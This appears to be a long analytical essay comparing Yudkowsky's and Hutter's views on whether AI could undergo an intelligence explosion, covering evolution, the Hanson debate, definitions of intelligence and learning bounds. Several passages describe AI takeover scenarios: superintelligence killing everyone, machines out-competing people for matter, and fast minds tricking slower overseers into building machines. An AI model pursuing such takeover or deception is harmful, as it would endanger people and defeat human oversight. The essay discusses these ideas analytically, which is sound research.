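Adding uranium to a reactor raises $k$, because a neutron has more atoms to hit before it escapes. Yudkowsky thinks adding compute to an AI could also raise its $k$, since a better algorithm is worth more when it runs on more hardware. He compares this to paying $1 million for an innovation that makes all of a company's processes 1% better, which would be a terrible purchase for a company worth $10 million and an excellent one for a company worth $1 billion. A careless group that ran a promising AI on 100,000 times as much compute could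 therefore push its $k$ from below 1 to above 1. He sees almost no way to estimate how likely this is.

Yudkowsky says that he doesn't mean the reactor as an argument by analogy, and it would be a weak one. The forum essay *Why AI may not foom* points out that the reactor doesn't show how long an AI's improvement would take. A bigger problem is that $k$ stays nearly constant while a reactor like Fermi's runs, whereas an AI may use up its easiest improvements first, which would lower $k$. An AI could start with $k = 1.5$, improve rapidly for a while and then level off once $k$ fell below 1.

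Yudkowsky describes an extreme case of this, which he calls an intelligence fizzle, in which returns grow only with the logarithm of the work put in. With logarithms to base 10, an AI that puts in 1,000 units of work gets 3 units back. If it reinvests those as well, its return is the logarithm of 1,003, or about 3.001, so reinvestment adds almost nothing. The two other outcomes he considers are an intelligence combustion, in which $k$ is slightly above 1 and AI gradually speeds up the world economy, and the explosion he expects.

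### What human evolution can show

Yudkowsky's main evidence that self-improvement would not fizzle out is that natural selection produced human intelligence with no clear sign of diminishing returns. He uses intervals of about 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus*, an early upright-walking relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million years from *Homo erectus* to modern humans. If each step up in intelligence had needed ten times as much selection as the last, we would expect the second interval to be much longer than the first. He admits that the species are arbitrary markers, and he ultimately relies on the overall pattern in the record of skulls, tools and campfires.

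A good objection to this is that if selection came to focus more strongly on brains, more of it happened in the same number of years, and a steady pace could hide diminishing returns. Yudkowsky agrees that selection on brains almost certainly intensified, but he answers that a mutation can't spread unless it helps enough. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction $s$ has a chance of about $2s$ of spreading through a population of $N$, and takes about $2\ln(N)/s$ generations to do so. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with an advantage of 3% has a 6% chance and takes 768 generations. One with an advantage of 0.3% has a 0.6% chance and takes nearly 7,700. If the benefit of each mutation had collapsed, the brain would have almost stopped evolving.

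This limits only how far the reproductive benefit can have fallen. If people strongly preferred mates who were slightly cleverer than the rest, a tiny gain in intelligence could have led to many more children. Yudkowsky concedes that such preferences would weaken his argument somewhat, because an AI working on protein folding gets no such bonus for being slightly better.

Yudkowsky's second argument is based on brain size. Human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees, and they use roughly 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19%. If more thinking were of little use, the brain would have shrunk to save energy. It grew, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, for example, people may buy so much more of it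 that they spend more on it in total.

The fourfold increase in brain size from chimpanzees to humans counts against the view that every modest gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. But it can't show what more hardware alone would bring, since the algorithms improved at the same time. Yudkowsky thinks the improved algorithms account for most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. He calls the evidence on hardware very uninformative in quantitative terms, and notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. Among people today, brain size and measured IQ correlate at only about 0.3, which childhood nutrition could partly explain.

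*Why AI may not foom* also objects that an AI confined to its existing hardware can improve only its software, whereas evolution could improve many things at once. These included the number of neurons, the connections between them and, once people started cooking, the supply of calories. If these factors multiply together, improving one makes improving the others more valuable, and intelligence can rise steadily even if the returns on better algorithms are falling. The objection is weaker against an AI that can rent more servers.

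The evidence suggests that getting from ape to human intelligence was not especially hard for natural selection, but it doesn't directly show how hard it is to go beyond human intelligence. Yudkowsky argues that there is no reason for improvement to become suddenly harder just past the human level, and that it should be easier for engineers, who can plan ahead, than it was for blind selection. Both points seem reasonable, but even if improvement doesn't suddenly become harder at the human level, it could still become harder soon after.

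### One-time gains, speed and numbers

Humans may also owe much of their lead over chimpanzees to gains that can happen only once. People landed on the Moon because billions of them could share knowledge through speech and writing, not just because each had a better brain. If language was a threshold, an AI can't cross it again. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have barely crossed it, since they can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another or make a thousand Einsteins, as AI systems might. He then offers a counterargument to his own reply, that going from no sharing to a little may matter far more than going from a little to perfect sharing. He concedes that growth records can hardly settle the matter and relies instead on his judgment that the big thresholds are unlikely to all lie in the past.

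Neurons fire at most about 200 times per second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Yudkowsky concludes that a mind could run a million times as fast as a human one, and do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. But particle physicists have to wait for accelerators and astronomers for telescope time, so thinking faster might not speed up their research much. Yudkowsky answers that most laboratories close at night, so their researchers' brains must limit them more than their instruments do. This is a reasonable point about human laboratories, but if the researchers thought a million times faster, the instruments would soon become the bottleneck. Yudkowsky accepts that waiting for experiments could slow self-improvement, as delayed neutrons slow the chain reaction in a reactor. How much a fast mind could do without new data is a separate dispute.

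Yudkowsky expects the least from adding more minds. In 1999, Kasparov played a chess game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. He won in 62 moves, although his opponents together had roughly 10,000 times as many synapses. Yudkowsky took this as a sign of how badly human brains combine. He later noted that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussion forum, which "weakens the degree of evidence substantially".

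This ranking sets him apart from the 2026 report that Hutter co-signed. The report's best argument for scaling was that more compute could run millions of copies of a human-level system, while Yudkowsky would rather use the same compute for fewer, better minds. The two views are closer than they look, because he blames people's poor teamwork on slow speech and long schooling, and copies of an AI would need neither.

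### Hanson's objection

Hanson accepts that growth could become extremely fast. In 2008 he estimated, based on earlier jumps in growth such as farming and industry, that the next one could bring an economy that doubles in a week to a month. But he doubts that a single AI, or a small team of them, could get far ahead of everyone else.

Hanson asks readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results to itself and plans to emerge suddenly and take over the world. The closest real case he knows is Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubts that even seeing modern software in advance would have helped Engelbart much, because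 useful tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replies in the debate that Engelbart's process wasn't recursive enough, because too little of what the team produced improved its ability to produce more. *Why AI may not foom* makes the same point with an example. If a programmer spends 5% of her time searching through code, even a perfect search tool makes her only about 5% faster. Engelbart's tools did not change his team's brains.

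The essay then applies the same arithmetic to AI. If an AI's thinking is spread evenly over twenty components, making one infinitely fast speeds up the whole by about 5%, and making nineteen infinitely fast makes the whole only twenty times as fast. If intelligence is like this, an AI needs many separate improvements, as Hanson expects. Yudkowsky's reply explains why Engelbart failed, but doesn't show that an AI would avoid the same problem.

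Hanson also tested the theory against history. This was arguably the closest it came to a test in the debate, and it did not do well. If changes to the process that does the improving matter most, he argued, the greatest accelerations should have come with human culture, and smaller ones with writing and science. Yet humans, farming and industry brought increases in growth of similar size, and writing hardly caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was reading too much into his account, and that he hadn't been thinking of farming at all. Hanson replied that if such changes didn't cause past accelerations, there was less reason to expect one to cause the next.

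Hanson also objects that innovations spread. Competitors copy each other, hire each other's staff and adopt common standards, so the leader rarely gets far ahead. He thinks this is why the winners were less dominant in the transitions to farming and industry than in earlier ones. Yudkowsky accepts the point for human economies. In his figures, China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at 3%, because China could easily import knowledge that others had already produced. But he notes that early humans kept pulling away from chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements couldn't spread to another species.

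Whether AI resembles the economies or the species depends on how easily one system can use another's improvements. In 2013 Yudkowsky expected AI designs to be too different to share much, and returns to be so high that a seven-day lead could become decisive. He admitted that open-source chess programs had progressed faster by sharing, and that this had moved him some way towards Hanson's view. The argument about sharing is separate from the one about $k$, because an economy of AI systems could improve explosively even if no single system could.

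### From self-improvement to capability gain

Yudkowsky restated his position in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet, who created the deep learning software Keras, had argued that an intelligence explosion was impossible. He held that intelligence depends on a body, a culture and an environment, so a better brain alone achieves little. He also argued that civilisation has long been improving itself, but bottlenecks have kept its progress roughly linear.

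In 1998 Yudkowsky coined the term *seed AI* for a system that starts the process by redesigning itself. The most important change in his reply comes near the start, where he prefers to talk about *capability gain*, meaning how a cognitive system's power grows with more resources and further optimization. He calls recursive self-improvement "only one input" to that question.

His example was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Starting with only the rules, it far surpassed the best human players in three days, without redesigning itself. He saw no sharp line between this program and a system that learns to reason or do science. In his account, a simple statistical rule, AlphaGo Zero, a human and an ideal predictor of the kind Solomonoff described learn successively more general classes of problem. The learning half of AIXI is also based on that ideal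 predictor, so he and Hutter have the same endpoint in mind for this progression.

AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can overtake centuries of human experience very quickly. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play as many games as training requires, whereas a scientist usually has to run an experiment to find out whether an idea is right. Yudkowsky acknowledged that somebody could argue for such a distinction, but said that to his knowledge nobody had yet.

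The reply also contains a rare numerical comparison of faster thinking with faster computers. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times as fast, without faster computers for their experiments, progress might speed up by a factor of 50. If today's researchers instead got processors 1,000 times as fast, he expected a factor of at most 5. Neither estimate is based on data, but they show that he expected bottlenecks to cancel most of a speed-up and still leave enough to matter.

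Chollet claimed that bottlenecks always stop self-improving systems. Yudkowsky replied that intelligent agents find ways around them, and that this is why the world economy has kept growing exponentially. He broadly agreed that science had recently progressed at a linear pace despite having more scientists, but he blamed human bureaucracies and didn't expect a single unified agent to have the same trouble. In much of MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky takes a limit on human progress that Chollet describes and asks why it would apply to a different kind of mind. This is effective against the claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible, but it gives little positive reason to expect one, and Yudkowsky says at the outset that he isn't trying to make the whole case.

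*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares of MIRI, is even less tied to a particular mechanism. Its central claim is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. This claim doesn't depend on whether the machine became superintelligent by rewriting itself, or on how long it took. The book's fictional scenario opens with a company giving its new AI, Sable, a huge amount of compute for one long run on hard mathematical problems.

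## What counts as more intelligence

Hutter and Yudkowsky partly mean different things by intelligence. Hutter's score depends only on the reward an agent earns, not on the resources it uses. A program that needs a warehouse full of computers gets the same score as one that runs on a phone if they choose the same actions. Yudkowsky has often treated intelligence as achievement relative to resources, which would make the program on the phone more intelligent.

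### Achievement and efficiency

At a 2006 meeting on artificial general intelligence, a researcher suggested measuring an agent's intelligence by its processing speed, memory and sensory bandwidth. By his own account, Yudkowsky replied that an agent is surely less intelligent if it needs more of these to do the same task. He was adapting a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wanted programmers to count lines of code as lines spent instead of lines produced. But the reply holds only if the task stays the same, and the researcher may have been assuming that agents with more speed and memory can do harder tasks.

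Yudkowsky's full definition of intelligence, explained in his 2013 paper, is "efficient cross-domain optimization". *Optimization* means steering the future towards outcomes the agent prefers, as Deep Blue steered a chessboard towards a win. It is *cross-domain* if it works on many kinds of problem. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. The word *efficient* distinguishes the engineer from natural selection, which also works across many domains but needs vastly more trials.

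Yudkowsky measures optimization in bits, by how rare it is for an outcome to be at least as good as the one the agent achieved. If only one possible outcome in 1,024 is that good, the agent has achieved 10 bits. He uses rarity because there is no common scale for the preferences of different agents. Legg and Hutter don't have this problem, because in their theory the rewards come from the environment and the total is scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

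The two definitions are otherwise close. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky listed Legg and Hutter's wording among the three closest to his own. Neither definition works as a practical test, though Legg and Hutter wrote in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that a definition ideally should. Nobody can compute their score, and Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can measure optimization power on a real-world problem.

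A reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that bits don't track difficulty very well. If the task is to print ten million identical binary digits, only two of the $2^{10{,}000{,}000}$ possible strings will do, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code achieve it. Far more strings would play as a pleasant song, so writing one counts as fewer bits although it is much harder. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only because people see the short program at once, and that it would be the harder of the two for somebody guessing at random. That is true, but it means that bits measure success against random guessing, which is rarely the comparison people have in mind when they call something intelligent.

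Accounting for efficiency is harder still. Yudkowsky had first suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used, and Hanson objected that this made little sense. Yudkowsky conceded that it was "a very naive method" and gave the example of one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but the second is probably much better designed. Random guessing, at one guess per operation, takes about a trillion operations to hit a 40-bit target, so the first mind does no better than chance. Guessing takes about $10^{24}$ operations to hit an 80-bit target, while the second mind needed only two trillion.

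He fell back on a ranking. If two minds have the same resources, the one that achieves more is more intelligent, and some pairs of minds may have no ranking at all. Now take a chess program that plays without a clock, and either move it to a computer ten times as fast or make the program itself ten times as efficient:

| Change | Hutter's score | Yudkowsky's ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faster computer, same moves in a tenth of the time | Same | Same |
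| Faster computer, same time per move, better moves | Higher | Same |
| More efficient program, same moves with a tenth of the operations | Same | Higher |
| More efficient program, same operations per move, better moves | Higher | Higher |

The definitions disagree in the two middle rows. In the second row, the program plays better only because it has more compute, so Yudkowsky's ranking doesn't credit the program. (Dividing by resources would give an even stranger result. Ten times as many guesses add only 3.3 bits, so a better computer would lower the random guesser's score from 40 bits per trillion operations to 4.3.) In the third row, the moves are the same, so Hutter's score doesn't change. Hutter asks whether the faster of two programs with identical behaviour is more intelligent, and leaves the question open.

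Resources are also hard to keep out of a definition based on achievement. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by comparison with large groups of human experts, but people with better tools can do more. In the extreme case, the experts could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. The comparison therefore limits them to the technology of 2010.

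By 2013, Yudkowsky no longer relied on efficiency when discussing an intelligence explosion. He wrote that he had invented his definition for other purposes and that it might not suit this one. He preferred to start from whatever in the brain lets people play chess, invent guns and work out gravity, and he counted renting more servers as a way for an AI to improve itself. On that looser view, the program in the second row has gained something that matters. Achievement and efficiency do differ, but the difference plays little part in Yudkowsky's main argument.

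He also warned that "choice of definitions has no power to affect physical reality". His example is Matt Mahoney's definition, under which an isolated program improves itself only if its Kolmogorov complexity rises. The program's state after $t$ steps can be reconstructed from the original program and the number $t$, which takes about $\log_2 t$ bits. After a year at $10^{18}$ steps per second, the program's complexity has risen by little more than 85 bits. This proves that self-improvement in Mahoney's sense is extremely slow, but it doesn't prove that useful improvement is slow. If AlphaGo Zero had taken its random numbers from a fixed formula, it would have barely improved by this measure while going from random play to beating every human.

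### Speed and intelligence

Hutter calls a rapid rise in compute a *speed explosion*, and argues that it need not be an intelligence explosion. Speeding up only the agent or only its environment changes how much information the agent has for each decision and how long it can think. If both speed up equally, the agent makes the same observations and takes the same actions as before, and it can't tell that anything has changed without an outside clock.

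Hutter applies this to a society of software minds living in a simulated world. If extra compute speeds up the minds and their world equally, the inhabitants notice nothing unless they can look out at the physical world, which appears to slow down. If their speed rises without limit by some finite date, as in Yudkowsky's series of chip doublings, their endless future fits into a finite period of outside time, and the physical world seems to them to stop. People outside would look slower to them but no less intelligent.

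Extra compute could instead support more inhabitants. No individual would then become faster, and Hutter expects each one's limited compute to limit its intelligence. The society as a whole might still become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. But Hutter sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how good it is.

The same events look very different from outside. Suppose the simulated world runs a thousand times as fast as ours, so that about 2.7 years pass there during one of our days. People outside could record that day and watch it in slow motion, but this would take them 2.7 years, and by then the society would be about 2,700 years further on. Eventually their recording equipment would fail to keep up. The recordings might also mean nothing to them, because the society has good reasons to compress its data, and perfectly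 compressed data looks like random noise.

Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable. Insiders wouldn't notice one if everything sped up together, and outsiders would lose track of it early on. This is a good argument against assuming that everyone would recognise one, but it concerns what people could perceive of the machines' thinking, and the machines' effects on the physical world could be obvious.

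Hutter's scenarios include such effects. He distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, from an outward one, in which more and more matter becomes computers. In an outward explosion, people would have to compete with the machines for resources, and he thinks they could probably only flee, until the machines expanded too fast to escape. People would notice this without measuring the machines' intelligence. Yudkowsky likewise writes that if something can build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the output of a star, it hardly matters whether anybody calls it intelligent.

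Speed alone could also have large effects. If the simulated society included researchers who needed nothing from outside, people could receive a thousand years' worth of inventions in a year, even though no researcher had become more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues accordingly include speed in their description of superintelligence, which should finish a task in perhaps a tenth of the time its human rivals need, or less. Speed also often improves decisions, because an anytime algorithm gets further on a faster computer before it has to answer. Hutter grants that speed and intelligence are hard to separate clearly.

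### Does a maximum score rule out an explosion?

AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence score, and Hutter writes that, taken at face value, this would make an intelligence explosion impossible. He tests the idea on worlds that contain only one game.

In a world of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), a perfect strategy is easy to learn, and nothing can play more intelligently than a player who follows it. A million times more compute would produce the same moves sooner, so a speed explosion in this world would not cause an intelligence explosion. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but no computer can search far enough to find it. Chess programs can keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it, and real programs can approach AIXI in the same way.

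Suppose the perfect chess program has intelligence $I = 1$, and at each time $t$ before 1 the best available program has intelligence $t$. Progress is steady and stops at the maximum, so there is no explosion. But the same programs can be measured on a different scale,

$$J = \frac{1}{1 - I}.$$

At time 0.9 the best program has $J = 10$, at 0.99 it has $J = 100$, and at 0.999 it has $J = 1{,}000$. $J$ goes to infinity as $t$ approaches 1, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Yet every program plays the same moves as before, and both scales rank the programs in the same order.

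The trick also works in reverse. If some ability $J$ doubles every year, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, then $I = 1 - 1/J$ goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The same growth looks like diminishing returns. Whether a curve shoots up or levels off can depend entirely on the scale, so a maximum score alone can't rule out an intelligence explosion.

Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program at $t + 0.001$ seems only a tiny bit more intelligent than one at $t$. He doubts that the mathematical singularity would come with a real intelligence explosion. But he thinks that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny lead could decide which agents survive or hold power. He compares this to races that athletes win by a split second, but admits the analogy is weak.

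Chess ratings provide a better example. The standard formula predicts that a program rated 400 points above an opponent will take 91% of the points against it, and a program rated 800 points above will take 99%. Measured against this opponent, the second program is only slightly better than the first. In a match between the two, however, the second would take 91% of the points. A score with a maximum can thus hide a large difference between two agents that are both near the top. (Ratings must stop rising somewhere too, since nothing beats perfect play.)

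Hutter's universal score can hide even larger differences, because it gives complicated environments so little weight. An environment with a complexity of 100 bits has a weight of $2^{-100}$, so going from total failure to complete success in it adds less than $10^{-30}$ to an agent's score. If the real world takes at least that many bits to describe, an agent could become far more capable in it with almost no change in its score. The agent would probably improve in many other environments as well, but the total gain might still be small.

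The weights are open to dispute in any case. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Ockham's razor behind the weights. Genewein and colleagues suggest that one could count only tasks of current or future interest to people. They note that a strict version of this would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees.

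The ceiling on intelligence would matter much more if people were already close to it. Software minds could then differ from people only in speed and information, and an outsider who replayed their society in slow motion could follow it. Hutter doubts that people are this close, because people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, dogs are more intelligent than worms, and he sees no sign that the progression ends with people. Still, he can't rule out that people are already nearly optimal at achieving their goals, since behaviour that once seemed irrational often turns out to make sense given the right goal.

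### Limits on any intelligence

Even if AIXI's score is far out of reach, a more ordinary limit could stop machines near the human level. Genewein and colleagues list several limits that apply to any intelligence, but say it is hard to tell from them whether a superintelligence could do particular things, such as cure ageing. The limits don't mark out a human level either.

Signals can't travel faster than light, and computing takes a minimum amount of energy. The brain is far from both limits. At body temperature, erasing one bit takes at least $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so a brain that uses 20 watts could in principle erase about $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits per second. Hutter cites estimates that the brain performs $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ operations per second. The brain therefore uses enough energy for at least several hundred thousand erasures per operation, far more than ordinary arithmetic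 needs.

Time and physical work are more serious constraints. An experiment on a living organism or an economy has to run at the pace of its subject, unless a simulation can replace it. Building things takes time, energy and materials. These constraints could greatly slow a superintelligence, but they affect human scientists too, and they limit the pace of progress more than the level it can reach.

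No intelligence can observe everything or measure it exactly. The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues that this limits intelligence, because errors in a prediction grow until the prediction is useless, and more compute doesn't help. For example, if the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements ten times as precise extend the forecast by less than a week.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) accepts that such limits are real, but finds no reason to think that people are close to them. Its main evidence comes from a forecasting tournament on questions such as whether Greece would stay in the European Union. The best participants, called superforecasters, had an average error score of 0.25 after the first year, compared with 0.37 for the others. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect forecasts score 0. By the end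 of the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.07. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. Most people are therefore well short of the limit on this kind of question. But because the superforecasters are also human, the results can't show how much further a machine could go.

Some events are probably impossible for any forecaster to predict. The same paper quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who ask how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. A superintelligence in 1870 could hardly have predicted their sex. It might still have had a large advantage over people in the many situations where good predictions are possible, or where it could respond quickly to unexpected events.

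Complexity theory shows that for some problems, the compute needed for an exact answer rises extremely fast as the problem gets larger. Genewein and colleagues note that these results often concern the worst case, and that approximate answers can take far less compute. A delivery company, for example, can do well with a route slightly longer than the shortest one. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that small advantages in intelligence can bring disproportionate rewards, so even when a problem is equally hard for everyone, a machine can win by getting slightly further than its rivals.

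The limits of logic seem the least likely to matter. No program can work out for every other program whether it will eventually stop. A related limit concerns the Busy Beaver numbers, which give the longest time a program of each size can run and still stop. A system can predict these numbers only up to a program size set by its own Kolmogorov complexity. Yudkowsky says that even a civilisation spanning a galaxy probably couldn't get very far with them, so this limit is "not very limiting". People have built science and technology knowing only the first few.

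A limit could stop machines at the human level only if it took effect just above what human brains can do, and none of these limits has any evident connection to brains. Genewein and colleagues expect the level AI reaches to depend more on diminishing returns, or on how long effective compute can keep growing.

### What survives once the terms are fixed

If Hutter and Yudkowsky both measured intelligence by what an agent achieves, and always stated how much compute and time it had, they could agree that a faster computer helps a program achieve more without making it a better program. They could also agree that AIXI's maximum score does not rule out an intelligence explosion.

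Whichever definition they used, Hutter and Yudkowsky would still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion could happen on fixed hardware. If every version of a program runs on the same computer for the same time, the version that achieves the most is also the most efficient, so both definitions rank the versions in the same order. Their disagreement depends on how much software can be improved and how quickly an AI could find the improvements.

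The value of fast thinking is also still disputed. A mind that runs a million times as fast as a person's has a million times as long to think about each new observation, but neither definition determines how much it can learn from the extra thought.

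## How much experience an agent needs

How much a fast mind can learn from a new observation depends on its *learning efficiency*, or how little experience it needs to predict or act well. In Hutter's theory, the best possible learner for prediction is Solomonoff's ideal predictor, the learning half of AIXI. Genewein and colleagues note that no other predictor makes fewer mistakes on average over all computable environments. A limit on its errors therefore shows how little data prediction can require in principle.

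### What prediction costs

Suppose that bits arrive one at a time, and that a computable rule $\mu$ determines the true probability that each bit is a 1. The ideal predictor doesn't know the rule, so its own probability may be wrong. In 1978, Solomonoff proved that the squared gaps between the two probabilities have a finite expected total, however long the sequence:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[(\xi_t - \mu_t)^2\big] \;<\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\, K(\mu)$$

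Here $\mu_t$ is the true probability at step $t$, $\xi_t$ is the predictor's, and $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the rule. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the bound in this form. If the rule takes 1,000 bits to write down, the total is at most about 347, apart from a constant that depends on the universal machine. A gap of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so on average no more than about 34,700 predictions can be off by that much or more, even in a sequence that never ends. (*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) has a limit twice as large, because it counts the gap once for each of the two possible bits.)

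The proof has three steps:

1. The predictor gives the true rule a starting weight of about $2^{-K}$. The probability it assigns to a whole sequence is therefore at least $2^{-K}$ times the true probability.
2. The logarithm of the ratio between the true probability and the predictor's can't exceed $K \ln 2$. This logarithm is the sum of the penalties that the predictor pays, step by step, for not knowing the rule.
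3. The expected penalty at each step is at least twice the squared gap. The squared gaps therefore add up to at most half of $K \ln 2$.

A simpler limit applies if the rule involves no randomness and the predictor always guesses the bit with more weight behind it. Each wrong guess then eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The true rule starts with a weight of $2^{-1000}$ and is never eliminated, so the predictor can make at most 1,000 mistakes.

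In a random world, even a predictor that knows the rule keeps making mistakes, since nobody can predict a fair coin. Hutter shows that if such a predictor makes $E$ errors, the ideal predictor makes at most $H + \sqrt{2EH}$ more, where $H$ is about $K \ln 2$. For a rule of 1,000 bits and a million unavoidable errors, the limit is about 38,000 extra errors, or 3.8%.

These numbers are very small, but a rule of 1,000 bits, which would fit into 125 characters of text, is also very simple. For text from the internet, $K$ would have to cover every name, date and fact in the text that nothing else implies. So the bound doesn't mean that a small sample of such text would be enough to predict the rest.

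The ideal predictor gains nothing from more compute, because by definition it has already taken every program into account. Its predictions can change only when new data arrives. Real systems can gain a lot from spending more compute on the same observations, up to the limit that the ideal predictor sets. For example, suppose the bits are the binary digits of $\pi$, starting at the billionth, and that a program of 1,000 bits can print them. The ideal predictor gets at most 1,000 of them wrong. A program without enough compute to calculate $\pi$ can't distinguish the digits from coin tosses, and gets half of them wrong for as long as it runs. With enough extra compute, it could find and run the short program, and its errors would stop without any new kind of data.

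### What action costs

An agent can need far more experience than a predictor, because it finds out only what happened after the action it took, while a predictor finds out the right answer after every guess.

A lock with a code of 20 binary digits has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible codes. If the lock shows only whether it has opened, and all codes are equally likely, the best strategy is to try codes without repeating any, which takes about 524,000 tries on average. AIXI can do no better than a person who writes down each failed code. The first failure rules out one code and provides about 0.0000014 bits of information, and an agent that thinks a million times faster learns no more from it.

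Somebody who watches the owner enter the code, guessing each digit before it appears, makes at most 20 mistakes. The difference grows quickly with the number of codes:

| Possible codes | Most mistakes when predicting the digits | Average tries to open the lock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 | 10 | about 510 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | about 524,000 |
| 1,073,741,824 | 30 | about 537 million |

*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives the general rule behind the middle column. A predictor's total penalty is at most the logarithm of one divided by the starting weight of the true candidate. With $N$ equally weighted candidates, this bound is the logarithm of $N$. Doubling the number of candidates therefore adds one mistake for the predictor but doubles the agent's tries.

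Most tasks give more feedback than this lock. Researchers often model them as a *Markov decision process*, an environment with a finite number of states in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. In many board games, for example, the position on the board matters but the moves that led to it don't. Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, asked how much experience an agent needs in such an environment if it doesn't know the probabilities. They measured this by *sample complexity*, a limit on the number of steps at which the agent's prospects fall short of the best possible by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. The limit has to hold with high probability. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

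$$\frac{S A}{\varepsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^3}$$

for $S$ states and $A$ actions. A reward counts $\gamma$ times as much for each step that the agent has to wait for it, which gives the agent an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps.

With 100 states, 10 actions, a horizon of 10 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ (1% of the highest possible total reward), the formula gives 100 million steps. Doubling the number of states doubles this figure, and doubling the horizon multiplies it by eight. The proof assumes that each action can lead to at most two states, and without this assumption the limit has another factor of $S$. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that no algorithm can do much better in every environment of this kind, however much it computes.

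A real environment may have no convenient list of states. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, therefore considered an agent that knows only that its environment is one of $N$ candidates. Each candidate can depend on the entire history in any way at all. Their algorithm works like this:

1. Among the remaining candidates, find the two that disagree most about the reward from some plan.
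2. If they disagree by a lot, follow the plan for a while and compare the actual reward with both predictions.
3. Drop a candidate once its predictions have been too far off in total.
4. If no two candidates disagree by much, follow the best plan for any one of them.

The number of steps at which this agent does badly grows roughly as $N \log^2 N$. For some sets of candidates, no algorithm can do much better. Lattimore and colleagues describe a set in which every candidate offers the same $N$ actions, but a different action is slightly better than the rest in each. An agent has to try essentially all the actions, and each one many times because the rewards are partly random. If the candidates include every computable environment, as they do for AIXI, no finite limit on the number of bad steps holds for all of them.

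The proofs contain constants as large as 65,536, so the formulas are better evidence of how the required experience grows than of how much is needed. They also describe the worst case. Lattimore and colleagues point out that their limit is very weak when the candidates have a common structure. If an agent treated every possible Markov decision process as a separate candidate, the limit would grow exponentially with the number of states, but the experience actually needed grows at most with the square of that number, because what the agent learns about one state rules out many candidates at once.

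An agent needs even less experience if it can choose informative experiments. Twenty yes-or-no questions can identify one candidate in a million if each question halves the remaining candidates. A lock with binary digits and a lamp that lights up under each correct one would open by the second try. An ordinary lock takes many more tries because it doesn't show which digits are correct. Much of the world is easier to learn about than an ordinary lock, since a physical law tested in one place holds everywhere else. But nobody has measured how closely the problems a superintelligence would need to solve resemble an ordinary lock.

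Another difficulty is that AIXI may never try an action it has a false belief about. Leike and Hutter cite Laurent Orseau's proof that AIXI doesn't learn to act optimally in every computable environment, even with unlimited time. An agent with the best possible predictor therefore won't necessarily learn everything it needs.

### The falling apple

Yudkowsky thinks that people greatly underestimate how much an ideal reasoner could infer from little data. He illustrates this with a story in *That Alien Message* (2008). On an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and potential Einsteins are a thousand times as common, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries about four million bits, or half a megabyte, over a month and a half. Another message of the same size arrives every ten years. People work out much of the physics of the senders' world, which has five dimensions of space, and so predict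 the fifth message almost exactly.

The story ends with these people tricking the senders into building tiny machines for them. This takes half a billion years on Earth but three days for the senders, who live far more slowly. Before this ending, Yudkowsky explains the moral. He says that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

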